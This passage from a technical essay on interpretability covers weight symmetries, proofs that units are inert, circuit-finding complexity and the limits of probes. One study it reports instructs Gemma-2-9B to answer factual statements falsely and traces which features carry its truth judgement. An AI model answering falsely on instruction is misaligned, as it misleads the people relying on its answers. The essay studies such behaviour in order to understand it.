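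The theorem covers plain attention, in which every position can draw on every other. Many language models also use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the text. This removes some of the symmetries. Suppose the distance between two words turns the key by 90 degrees relative to the query. The key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and its score with the query (1, 2) is −1 + 6 = 5. The altered key (1.5, 2) becomes (−2, 1.5), and its score with the altered query (2, 1) is −4 + 1.5 = −2.5, because the doubling and halving no longer cancel. For a complete transformer block, Tran and colleagues give changes that preserve the function but do not prove that there are no others.

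### Symmetries missing from the list

For many architectures nobody has a complete list. Zhao and colleagues report that in tanh networks, under known conditions, reordering units and flipping signs explain every case in which two networks compute the same function. ReLU networks are harder. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call a symmetry hidden if it doesn't come from reordering or rescaling units. A network with two successive layers of units is enough for an example:

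u1 = ReLU(x)

u2 = ReLU(−x)

v = ReLU(w·u1 + u2 − 1)

When x is negative or zero, u1 is zero and w has no effect. When x is positive, u2 is zero and v = ReLU(w·x − 1), which is zero whenever w is negative or zero. So w = −1 and w = −500 give the same v at every x, but w = 2 gives v = 1 at x = 1. Reordering and rescaling preserve the function at every setting of the weights, so one can derive them from the architecture alone, but the freedom in w exists only at some settings, so finding it requires looking at the particular network.

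Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which such freedom arises. In the example, u1 and v are never active together, so the weight between them doesn't matter. A unit in a later layer may never switch on, for instance because its weights and constant are negative while its inputs cannot be. A later ReLU may return zero throughout the region where some earlier weights have an effect. And if all activations reaching a layer lie in a smaller subspace, a unit's weights can change in directions perpendicular to that subspace without affecting the output.

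They also proved that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with nonzero volume has no hidden symmetries. The proof doesn't show how common such settings are, so they drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures and counted the independent directions in which a slight change of the weights altered the output. A network that reaches the maximum count probably has no hidden symmetries. At depth 4, 25 percent of networks reached it when the input and hidden layers had 5 units each, 48 percent with 10 units and 66 percent with 15. At depth 6, the figures were 1, 3 and 5 percent. The true shares may be higher, because the method can miss directions that matter only on untested inputs, and the networks were tiny and untrained. Still, the results suggest that deep ReLU networks often have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling.

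A proof that a listed change to the weights leaves the outputs the same still holds if the list of symmetries is incomplete. With an incomplete list, though, the outputs may not determine a weight even if no known symmetry changes it.

### What symmetries do to activations

Interpretability researchers often compare networks by their activations instead of their weights. A common tool is the similarity matrix, whose entry for a pair of inputs is the dot product of the hidden activations on those inputs. Theiss and colleagues analyzed how parameter symmetries change this matrix in networks with one hidden layer. Besides reordering, rescaling and sign flips, they considered units that cancel one another, copies that together replace one unit, units with constant output, and combinations based on identities such as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. They proved that, apart from reordering, these symmetries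 change the activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features (the activity of one unit across the inputs), or by undoing one of these operations.

Theiss and colleagues also give an exact test of whether two ReLU networks differ only by these symmetries. In each network, they group the units that switch on or off at the same boundary in the input space. Within each group, they multiply each unit's outgoing weight by the length of its incoming weight vector (including the constant) and add up the results. The networks are equivalent if they have the same total for every boundary and the same leftover linear term.

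In the 2×3 network, the total for the boundary at x = 0 is 3·2 = 6. In the 6×1 network it is 1·6 = 6, and with two copies of h1 whose outgoing weights are 1.5, it is 1.5·2 + 1.5·2 = 6. The total for h2 is zero because its outgoing weight is zero. A group with a nonzero total is essential, and every equivalent network must have at least one unit from it. The function therefore constrains the hidden layer, since every network that these symmetries connect to the 2×3 network has at least one unit that switches at x = 0.

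The similarity matrix also splits into an essential part, from the units in essential groups, and an auxiliary part, from all the others. At x = 1 the activations of h1 and h2 are (2, 2), and at x = 2 they are (4, 3). The similarity of the two inputs is 2·4 + 2·3 = 14, of which 8 is essential and 6 is auxiliary. If we multiply the incoming weight and constant of h2 by 10, the auxiliary part grows to 600 while y stays the same. Almost all of the similarity a researcher then measured would come from h2, which has no effect on the output.

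Theiss and colleagues demonstrated this on the XOR task, in which a network must tell whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, have different signs. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units, and the 296 that reached the target loss fell into six types. These types form two families of three. In one family the answer depends on the difference between the inputs, and in the other it depends on their sum. All six types are correct on the four XOR inputs, but the two families compute different functions on other inputs, and their similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then added a unit to a network from one family. The unit computed a feature from the other family and had an outgoing weight of zero. After they duplicated this unit and rescaled both copies, the network still computed exactly the same function, but its similarity matrix had moved toward that of the other family.

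The range of possible correlations with a fixed reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings, grows with the number of units in the network until it reaches limits that don't depend on what the network computes. If there are fewer test inputs than input dimensions, as often happens with images, the correlation can generally be made arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For ten such inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to reach these limits. A high similarity score between a wide network and a brain region is therefore weak evidence that the two compute the same thing, unless something else restricts how the network implements its function.

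### Choosing one network from many

One such restriction is to pick the network with the smallest sum of squared weights. Any incoming weight w and outgoing weight a with w·a = 6 give h1 the same effect on y. The sum w² + a² is 13 for the 2×3 network and 37 for the 6×1 network, and its minimum is 12, when both weights are √6, or about 2.45. The weights of h2 add to the sum but don't affect y, so they must all be zero. Theiss and colleagues proved that under this rule the auxiliary part of the similarity matrix disappears, and each essential feature counts in proportion to its total.

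The result is a single similarity matrix only if two conditions hold. First, the essential units must be able to produce the leftover linear term by themselves, with each total divided between units that face opposite ways, such as ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Second, there must be only one such division. Linear independence between the groups guarantees this. All six XOR types and the 2×3 network satisfy both conditions.

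Even then, the rule does not fix the number of units. We can replace h1 with two identical units whose incoming and outgoing weights are all √3. For positive x, each unit contributes 3x, so y is still 6x. The squared weights still sum to 12, and the similarity matrix is the same as with one unit. We therefore cannot tell from minimum-norm selection whether removing a single unit would eliminate the output.

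A related rule penalizes large activations on the test inputs instead of large incoming weights, and it may not select any network. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero at x = −1, 0 and 1. If those are the test inputs, one can keep enlarging the unit's incoming weights without increasing the penalty and shrinking its outgoing weight, so the penalty approaches zero but never reaches it.

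Theiss and colleagues limit their results to one hidden layer, and they don't claim that their symmetries account for every pair of networks with the same function. Zhao and colleagues point out that a deeper network has the symmetries of its parts, so activations in deep ReLU networks can also be reshaped without changing the output. The uniqueness result doesn't necessarily hold for deeper networks, because it leaves out symmetries that involve several layers. Trained networks also don't necessarily have minimal weights, although many training procedures penalize large ones.

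### Real features or artifacts of notation

Van Nierop considers quantities like the 2 in the 2×3 network to be redundant description, part of how someone wrote the network down rather than facts about the network itself. The analogy is to gauge invariance in particle physics, where many mathematical descriptions represent the same physical situation.

If that is right, an interpretability claim must remain true after we apply a proven symmetry. Suppose a researcher says that the third coordinate of a head's query encodes verb tense. In plain attention, an invertible matrix M can mix that coordinate with the others without changing the head's output, so the claim depends on the choice of coordinates, as do the weights of a probe. The claim that the head gives high scores to a verb and its subject remains true, because scores depend on the weights only through W_Q·W_Kᵀ. At x = 2, h1 has an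 activation of 4 and h2 has an activation of 3, but the claim that h1 is more active fails because rescaling h1 by a quarter reduces its activation to 1.

Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, argues that an operation's role depends not only on the function it computes but also on what produces its inputs and what uses its outputs. If so, no single standard of sameness suits every question, and a description is adequate if it keeps whatever determines the quantity to be explained. Suppose an engineer installs a monitor that raises an alarm when h1 exceeds 4. At x = 1, the alarm stays silent in the 2×3 network, where h1 is 2, and goes off in the 6×1 network, where h1 is 6. The scale of h1 therefore changes what the monitored system does, and rescaling can also affect later training and rounding.

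The two positions conflict less than they seem, because they suit different boundaries and records. For the output of one forward pass, van Nierop's reading is correct, and a claim that fails the symmetry test is not about how the network gets its answers. A claim about one particular copy of the weights, such as where to set the alarm or which unit to remove, may legitimately depend on coordinates. But it holds only for that copy and needs rechecking whenever the weights change, even if the outputs stay the same.

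Claims of absence are harder to defend on either reading. Adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero to a ReLU network doesn't change the network's function, whatever feature the unit computes, so output data can never rule out such a unit. A more useful claim is often that no unit computing the feature contributes to the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the outgoing weights are enough to check this for all inputs. In a deeper network, a unit with nonzero outgoing weights may still have no effect because later units stay off on the inputs of interest, and a proof must then include a specification of those inputs.

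## Proving that a unit has no effect over a stated range of inputs

Even if no symmetry hides a quantity, it may have no effect on the network's output for the inputs that matter. Formal verification can prove this for a stated range of inputs, such as every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A program computes bounds on what the network can do anywhere in that range, so the result covers infinitely many inputs, including those nobody has tested.

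### Bounding a unit's input

If a unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − 3) and both x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, the number inside the ReLU is largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it equals 1 − 0 − 3 = −2. The unit therefore returns zero everywhere in this range and contributes nothing to the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights are. If x1 can reach 5, the unit returns 2 at x1 = 5 and x2 = 0. The proof for the smaller range is still correct, but it doesn't cover this input.

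Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer. For each unit, the program multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits, then adds the constant. This gives an upper bound on the number inside the ReLU, and swapping the limits gives a lower bound. The ReLU turns negative limits into zero, and the resulting intervals become the input ranges for the next layer. This takes about as much computation as a few forward passes. An upper bound of zero or less proves that a unit is always off, but a positive bound doesn't show whether the unit can turn on, because the true maximum may be zero or less.

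Two layers are enough to make the bounds too loose. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

u1 = ReLU(x)

u2 = ReLU(−x)

v = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1.5)

Both u1 and u2 range from 0 to 1, so interval bounds allow the input of v to reach 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. But u1 and u2 are never positive together, so their sum is at most 1. The input of v therefore never exceeds −0.5, and v is always off. Interval bounds can't show this because they are calculated as if u1 and u2 could vary independently.

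### Exact search

Mixed-integer programming keeps track of such connections. It maximizes a quantity subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. In this example, the constraints for u1 are

u1 − n1 = x

0 ≤ u1 ≤ z1

0 ≤ n1 ≤ 1 − z1

z1 = 0 or 1

The variable z1 is a switch. If it is 1, then n1 must be 0, so u1 equals x and x cannot be negative. If z1 is 0, then u1 is 0 and x cannot be positive. Together the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. The limits of 1 come from the range of x, and other units need other limits. A second set of constraints, with a switch z2, describes u2.

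The solver then maximizes u1 + u2 − 1.5. If exactly one switch is on, the maximum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If both switches have the same setting, x must be 0 and the value is −1.5. These cases cover every x in the range, so v is always off.

With 100 units there would be more than 10^30 combinations of switches, so solvers try to avoid checking them all. They first let each switch take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then imply u1 ≤ (1 + x)/2 and u2 ≤ (1 − x)/2, so u1 + u2 is at most 1, which shows that v is off without trying any combination. If this relaxation had not shown that v is off, the solver would have set one switch to 0 and then to 1, and bounded each case separately. This procedure, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer, but in the worst case the number of cases doubles with each added unit.

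Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the solver doesn't need to find the exact maximum. A negative upper bound proves that the unit is always off, and a single input that makes it fire disproves this.

### Removing units that are always off

Serra and colleagues call two networks locally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated range. They prove that deleting units that are always off over that range leaves a locally equivalent network, since later units lose only terms that were zero. Deleting v may also leave other units with no effect on the output. If v is the only unit that takes input from u1, u1 has no effect on the output for x between −1 and 1, even though its activation reaches 1.

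A unit that is always on can be redundant without being inert. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x + 1) is x + 1 and ReLU(2x + 5) is 2x + 5, which equals twice the first plus 3. One can therefore delete the second unit and compensate by adjusting the first unit's outgoing weights and the next layer's constants. Without those adjustments, deleting it would change what the next layer receives.

Training strongly affects how many units one can prove dead. Serra and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took every possible image with pixel values between 0 and 1 as the input range. They trained 31 networks for each combination of width and training penalty. With no penalty on the weights, they could not remove any units. With a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights, they could remove, on average, about 19 of 100 units in the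 first layer and 11 of 100 in the second. Accuracy was also higher with the penalty, at 98.14 percent compared with 98.00 percent without it.

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, sped up the search by taking advantage of disproof being easier than proof. Their program first runs the training images and crosses off every unit that is on for some images and off for others. The solver then looks for an input that puts as many of the remaining units as possible into a state not yet observed. The program crosses those units off and repeats the search. When the solver proves that no such input exists, every remaining unit is always on or always off. On MNIST, the median speedup over the 2020 method was 83-fold. They doubled the width or added layers until most MNIST runs took more than three hours, reaching two layers of 800 units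 or five layers of 100. They say that the method doesn't apply to very large networks.

They also tested relying on the training images instead of a proof. Depending on the dataset, 32 to 42 percent of neurons never changed state on those images, and only about 1 percent of these neurons changed state on the test images. Observing the neurons was thus a good guide to their behavior on new images of the same kind. Weight size was a worse guide, because some connections of units that were provably always off had weights so large that pruning from smallest to largest would have reached them only at the 99th percentile.

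A proof over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is much stricter, because most of those images look like static. A unit that fires only on static fails the test even if it never fires on a handwritten digit. The claimant can narrow the range if a formula captures what realistic inputs have in common. The 2021 paper limited the total brightness of an image to between 15 and 320, out of a maximum of 784. Among runs that finished in time, this shortened the typical running time by about 18 percent.

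### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces some behavior by itself. Proposing one implies that replacing the other components would hardly change the output. Researchers usually test this on a sample of inputs, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove it over continuous ranges of inputs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Their basic guarantee covers every image that differs from one of three test images of the same class by at most a set amount in each pixel. For these images, setting all components outside the circuit to zero keeps the score of the correct class within a chosen tolerance of its value in the full network. The guarantee doesn't extend to other images, and it shows only that removing those components has a small effect, not that it has none.

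To find a circuit, the program starts with the whole network and tries to delete one component at a time, working back from the output. Each deletion stands only if a verifier proves that the difference between the reduced network and the original stays within the tolerance over the whole range. Each check runs branch and bound for at most 45 seconds, and some end without an answer. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same procedure but checked only the sampled images, which took less than half a second per circuit on average. They then tested whether the resulting circuits held over the whole range.

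| Task | Components in the network | Components in the proven circuit (average) | Time per proven circuit (average) | Circuits from sampling that held over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 46.5% |

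(A filter is a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in an image.) Most circuits found by sampling failed verification, although the proven ones were only slightly larger. This is compatible with the 1 percent figure for silent neurons because the tests differ. New test images are typical inputs, whereas a verifier searches for the worst image in the neighborhood, and a circuit fails if even one image slightly exceeds the tolerance. Agreement on three images therefore doesn't establish agreement on nearby ones, though the circuits may still fail rarely in use.

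Setting components to zero is only one intervention. In the network above, v is off for every x between −1 and 1. But suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = −1, where u2 = 1, and patches in u1 = 1 from a run on x = 1. The input of v is now 0.5, so v fires. The exact search excluded this combination because no single input produces it. The interval bound was 0.5 because it included the combination. A claim of inertness therefore has to specify the permitted interventions as well as the inputs.

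Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee keeps the sampled images fixed but lets the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that some image in the range would give them. These proofs took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. Between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found by replacing components with zeros or averages met this stricter standard, depending on the task and the replacement. On CIFAR-10, the proven circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so the proofs established a near-absence of effect for only about six.

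Both guarantees apply to the deleted components as a group. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x with three separate units. For x between 0 and 1, deleting the first two units together changes nothing, but deleting either one alone changes the output, so neither is inert. A program that deletes one component at a time would keep both, so finding a component in a circuit doesn't prove that it is needed.

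### How hard the problem is in general

Better engineering will extend these methods, but computational complexity limits how far. Hadad and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is already NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

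Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classify many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons by computational difficulty. Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-hard. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs puts the problem in a class that researchers believe is harder still. The difficulty remains when the network has few layers. It also remains when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size, under all five kinds of approximation they study.

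Of the problems Adolfi and colleagues study, the one closest to a claim of inertness is circuit robustness. The problem is to decide whether the output for one input stays the same whenever up to k neurons are removed from a given set. A single removal that changes the output disproves robustness, but a proof of robustness has to cover every combination. A set of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, each requiring one forward pass, which is manageable. A set of 100 has more than 10^30. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable in general but manageable when the set is small. Their corresponding result for all inputs also requires the number of input units to be small.

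These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network (unless the whole family of hard problems turns out to be easy), but they don't rule out success on a particular network. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Solvers developed for other hard problems often work well in practice, and the single-input version of circuit finding can be translated into a form these solvers can use. An easier goal is to find a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for this, but the circuit may include many neurons that do nothing.

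Short proofs about single units are still possible. The interval calculation for ReLU(x1 − x2 − 3) took one line, and it would be no longer in a larger network, provided that the range of the unit's inputs is known. The hardness results apply to methods that must always give the right answer, so they don't cover interval bounds, which sometimes give no answer.

### The distance to a large language model

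According to Hadad and colleagues, the leading verifiers handle models with about a million parameters and routinely certify moderately large image networks, but major challenges remain for transformers. Rnj-1, the language model with the near-dead neurons discussed earlier, has several thousand times as many parameters. It also has more than half a million MLP neurons, while the largest network in the circuit experiments had 72 components to sort. Proofs like those in the table are therefore far from feasible for such a model as a whole.

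With smoother activation functions, a proof can only put an upper bound on a unit's effect. If the unit with input x1 − x2 − 3 used SiLU instead of ReLU, its output for x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 would lie between about −0.24 and −0.07. Replacing that output with the constant −0.155 would cause an error of at most about 0.083 times the outgoing weight. Later layers could then enlarge or shrink this error.

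Some narrower proofs do carry over. Normalization fixes the length of the vector that an MLP block receives, whatever the prompt. With two coordinates and no further rescaling, that length is at most √2, so x1 − x2 cannot exceed 2 and the ReLU unit's input cannot exceed −1. The unit would therefore be off for every possible prompt, whatever the earlier layers compute. This proof relies on the constant of −3. Many open language models have no constants in their MLP units, so some direction of the input vector always gives a unit a positive input, and the proof fails.

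An investigator can also replace the continuous range with a finite list of prompts. Running the model on each prompt with and without the unit determines whether the unit has an effect for any prompt on the list, even in a model with billions of parameters. This takes two forward passes per prompt if the investigator records only the next-word probabilities.

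## Reading a quantity out: what a probe shows about its presence and use

The proofs and comparisons so far apply to a unit that someone has already identified. Many claims concern a quantity whose location is unknown, such as an internal distinction between true and false statements. Researchers usually look for such a quantity with a probe.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many labeled inputs and records the activations at one place, such as the residual stream at layer 20. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for activations h from inputs with one label and negative for those from inputs with the other. The network's weights stay fixed. Finally, she measures how often the probe is right on inputs not used to train it.

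In the 2×3 network, suppose x lies between −1 and 0. Then h1 and y are both zero, so neither determines x. But h2 is x + 1, so the probe h2 − 1 recovers x exactly. h2 still has no effect on the output, because the network multiplies it by zero.

People easily confuse three claims about a quantity. It is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The network uses it if changing it inside the network changes the output. It is absent if the activations carry no information about it. A successful probe proves that the quantity is decodable and therefore present, but the network may not use it, just as it does not use h2. A failed probe doesn't prove that the quantity is absent or unused, because another probe might recover it, and the network may use it in a form that this probe cannot decode.

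Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, state the asymmetry in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For any quantity V,

I(V; probe's output) ≤ I(V; activations)

because the probe computes its output from the activations and cannot add information about V. A good score therefore sets a minimum on what the activations contain. No score, however poor, sets a maximum.

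### Controls for a successful probe

If each activation vector has 2,000 coordinates and there are only 400 training inputs, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, even random ones. The probe should therefore be judged only on held-out inputs, where it should be more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Held-out accuracy may still reflect what the probe learned and not what the network represents. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reviews two remedies. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe learns these about as well as the real labels, its success reveals little about the network. The other remedy, conditional probing, deals with correlated features. For example, many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may only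 recognize words. Giving the probe each word's identity as a separate input helps show whether the activations add any information about the category beyond the word itself.

Scores for different quantities are also hard to compare. In a speech model, Shen and colleagues decoded the speaker's identity with 94.5 percent accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3 percent, but this doesn't show that the speaker has more influence on the activations. They instead predict the activations from a list of features and measure how much the error grows when they drop one. This puts the features on a common scale, but they note that the method is still observational, so it can't show what role a feature plays in the computation.

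### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

The probe may be too weak. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let the label be whether they are equal. A linear probe computes w1·a + w2·b + c. Its scores for the two equal pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two unequal pairs. A correct probe would need 2c to be positive for the equal pairs and negative for the unequal ones, which is impossible. The product a·b does give the label, since it is 1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they are not. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded such pairs in 64-dimensional vectors. Linear probes were right 50.1 percent of the time, which is about chance, while probes that could multiply coordinates were always right.

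A probe may also miss a quantity because it is applied to the wrong layer. Karim and colleagues gave language models prompts that assigned a word to one key and, after 256 tokens of filler, another word to a second key. After more filler, the prompts asked for the first word. There were about 50 candidate words, so chance was about 2 percent. On the trials where Qwen2.5-3B answered with a wrong candidate, they trained linear probes to recover the right one. The probe on the final layer recovered it in 73.9 percent of these trials, the probe on layer 18 in 8.3 percent, and the probe on the initial embedding in 1.9 percent.

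The later layers receive only the activations that layer 18 passes on, so any information about the word in the final layer must already be present at layer 18. It may be at another position in the text, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Someone who had probed only layer 18 might therefore have wrongly concluded that the model had lost nearly all information about the word.

### Decodable answers that the network doesn't give

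The low score at layer 18 also makes the final-layer result more credible, because a probe that had memorized its trials could have done so at layer 18 as well. But the final-layer score falls to 39.0 percent with 512 tokens of filler. In a harder task, where the same key receives several values in turn, it is 35.4 percent with 256 tokens and 12.4 percent with 512. The paper also gives two figures for the model's own accuracy in the main setting, 20.0 and 10.7 percent.

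Karim and colleagues describe the right word as present but not used. This is true if the record is only the word the model chooses, but the right word probably left a trace in the output probabilities even when the model chose another. The probe reads the same final vector that normalization and the output matrix turn into logits. Since there are many more logits than coordinates, the full set of logits generally determines the vector's direction. An observer who has every log-probability could therefore train a similar probe on the output.

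A network that counts objects provides a clearer case of a quantity going unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no errors. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each, plus an extra vector, called CLS, that collects information for the final classification. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single vectors, and patched vectors between 20 pairs of images that differed in the number of objects.

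In the final layers, probes recovered the count from an object's patch more than 90 percent of the time, but replacing that patch's vector did not change the answer. This follows if the classifier reads only CLS, as it normally does in this architecture, because nothing in an object's patch can reach the output after the last attention step, just as h2 cannot reach y.

In the middle layers, the mismatch was reversed. Huang and Chang took the vector of an object that appeared in both images of a pair and copied it from the two-object run into the one-object run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from such patches only weakly. When they copied a rectangle's vector from a three-object image into a run on the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 but never reached 3, so something other than the count may have affected the answer. Patching a whole vector shows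 that the network uses something in it, but not which quantity.

From the middle layers on, a probe could read the count from the CLS vector with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching that vector changed the answer only in the final layers. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the count in the middle-layer CLS vector. Huang and Chang suggest that attention may still be moving information from the objects into CLS at that stage, which could undo the patch.

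A failed intervention shows less when the probe is weaker. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from one language model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. Accuracy averaged 66 percent across pairs of 14 models, compared with 55 percent when the labels were shuffled and 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. The probes therefore beat the stronger baseline by about three points.

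Usama and Chang then removed the directions most useful to the probe. This changed 1.5 percent of answers on problems that all 14 models had solved, but there were only five such problems. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, it changed 5.5 percent. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. A more cautious reading is that the probe found little information, so removing it would have had little effect in any case.

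### When the probe and the network use different directions

A probe may read a quantity that the network uses, but from different activations than the network relies on. In the 2×3 network at x = 1, both h1 and h2 are 2, and the probe h2 − 1 correctly returns 1. Setting h2 to 5 raises the probe's reading to 4 but leaves y at 6, while setting h1 to 8 raises y to 24 and leaves the reading at 1. An experimenter who changed only h2 would therefore conclude that the network doesn't use x, even though it does.

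This possibility complicates the largest of these studies, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which examined six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from training step 1,000 onward. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of adding random directions of the same length.

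In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, all in the first 2,000 steps, the push made the right answer less likely. The fifth effect was positive, but it appeared only in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 and was gone at step 16,000. About two of 48 tests would fall outside that range by chance alone.

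Xun's data contain no lasting causal stage, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable before they become causal. Xun reports that they became readable first in all 11 units with one pattern, but that order appears to be part of the pattern's definition. For the two largest models, measurement noise was also about twice the largest effect in the study.

The results also don't show that the models ignored the quantity. By the end of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's output scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.909, so the information reached the output. Steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the output, but the information may have reached it by another route, as x does through h1.

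Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked inside a single probe direction. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when judging factual statements, and used an existing probe that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, let them break the probe's score into parts:

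w·h ≈ f1·(w·d1) + f2·(w·d2) + …

Here fi is how active feature i is and di is its direction. They ranked the features by the size of w·di, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and separately by how strongly a tiny change in each feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and only 22 of their top 200.

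They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features with the largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

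The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. This is partly because alignment does not measure how active a feature is, and a feature with a large w·di contributes nothing to the score while fi is zero. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of answers, so the model does use some of what the probe reads. But the changes did not make the model honest: in a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statement was true.

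A probe's weights can also depend on how it is trained. Tiwari and colleagues trained another kind of linear probe with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but its 30 most heavily weighted features changed almost completely between no penalty and the strongest one. Since such different probes read the same quantity about equally well, their weights are poor evidence of how the network computes it.

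### Probes that are too powerful

A probe can also decode quantities that the network never computed. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, a probe of unlimited capacity could work as a lookup table, identifying the input from the activations and returning anything that can be computed from that input.

Intervening on the network doesn't avoid this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. These tests use an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates and back. The researcher assigns some of the new coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, replaces their values with those from a run on another input, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Most researchers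 allow only linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
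- The network solves the task.

In effect, the map can act as a lookup table that uses activations to identify inputs, finds what the algorithm would return after the swap, and outputs activations that produce that result, so the match comes from the map.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on held-out examples. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names recur. Non-linear maps achieved a perfect match in untrained Pythia models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.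 Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when training was complete.

In another task, the maps failed for one algorithm, which stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. Still, powerful maps can find an algorithm in a network that doesn't run it, while linear maps can miss what a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these risks, and note that earlier research on probes never settled the same question.

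### Deriving the permitted probes from coordinate freedom

Lee and Kondor propose a principle for part of this choice. If two models give the same output scores for every input, any property readable from the final hidden vectors of the first should also be readable from those of the second. They prove that if the vectors span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank, the two sets of vectors differ only by an invertible linear change of coordinates, plus a constant shift if the output layer has constants. A fair family of probes should therefore work equally well after any such change.

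Suppose a model stores the pair (p, q) and we want to read p. A probe restricted to a single coordinate can do this. If the model instead stores (p + q, p − q), which carries the same information, that probe fails, but an unrestricted linear probe can still recover p as half the sum of the two coordinates.

Lee and Kondor also require the family to be linear and to have a finite number of adjustable coefficients, which excludes the lookup table. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree (apart from the trivial family that always returns zero). Linear probes are degree 1, and probes that may also multiply two coordinates are degree 2. This gives a reason beyond convenience to use linear probes, and to try degree 2 probes next if they fail.

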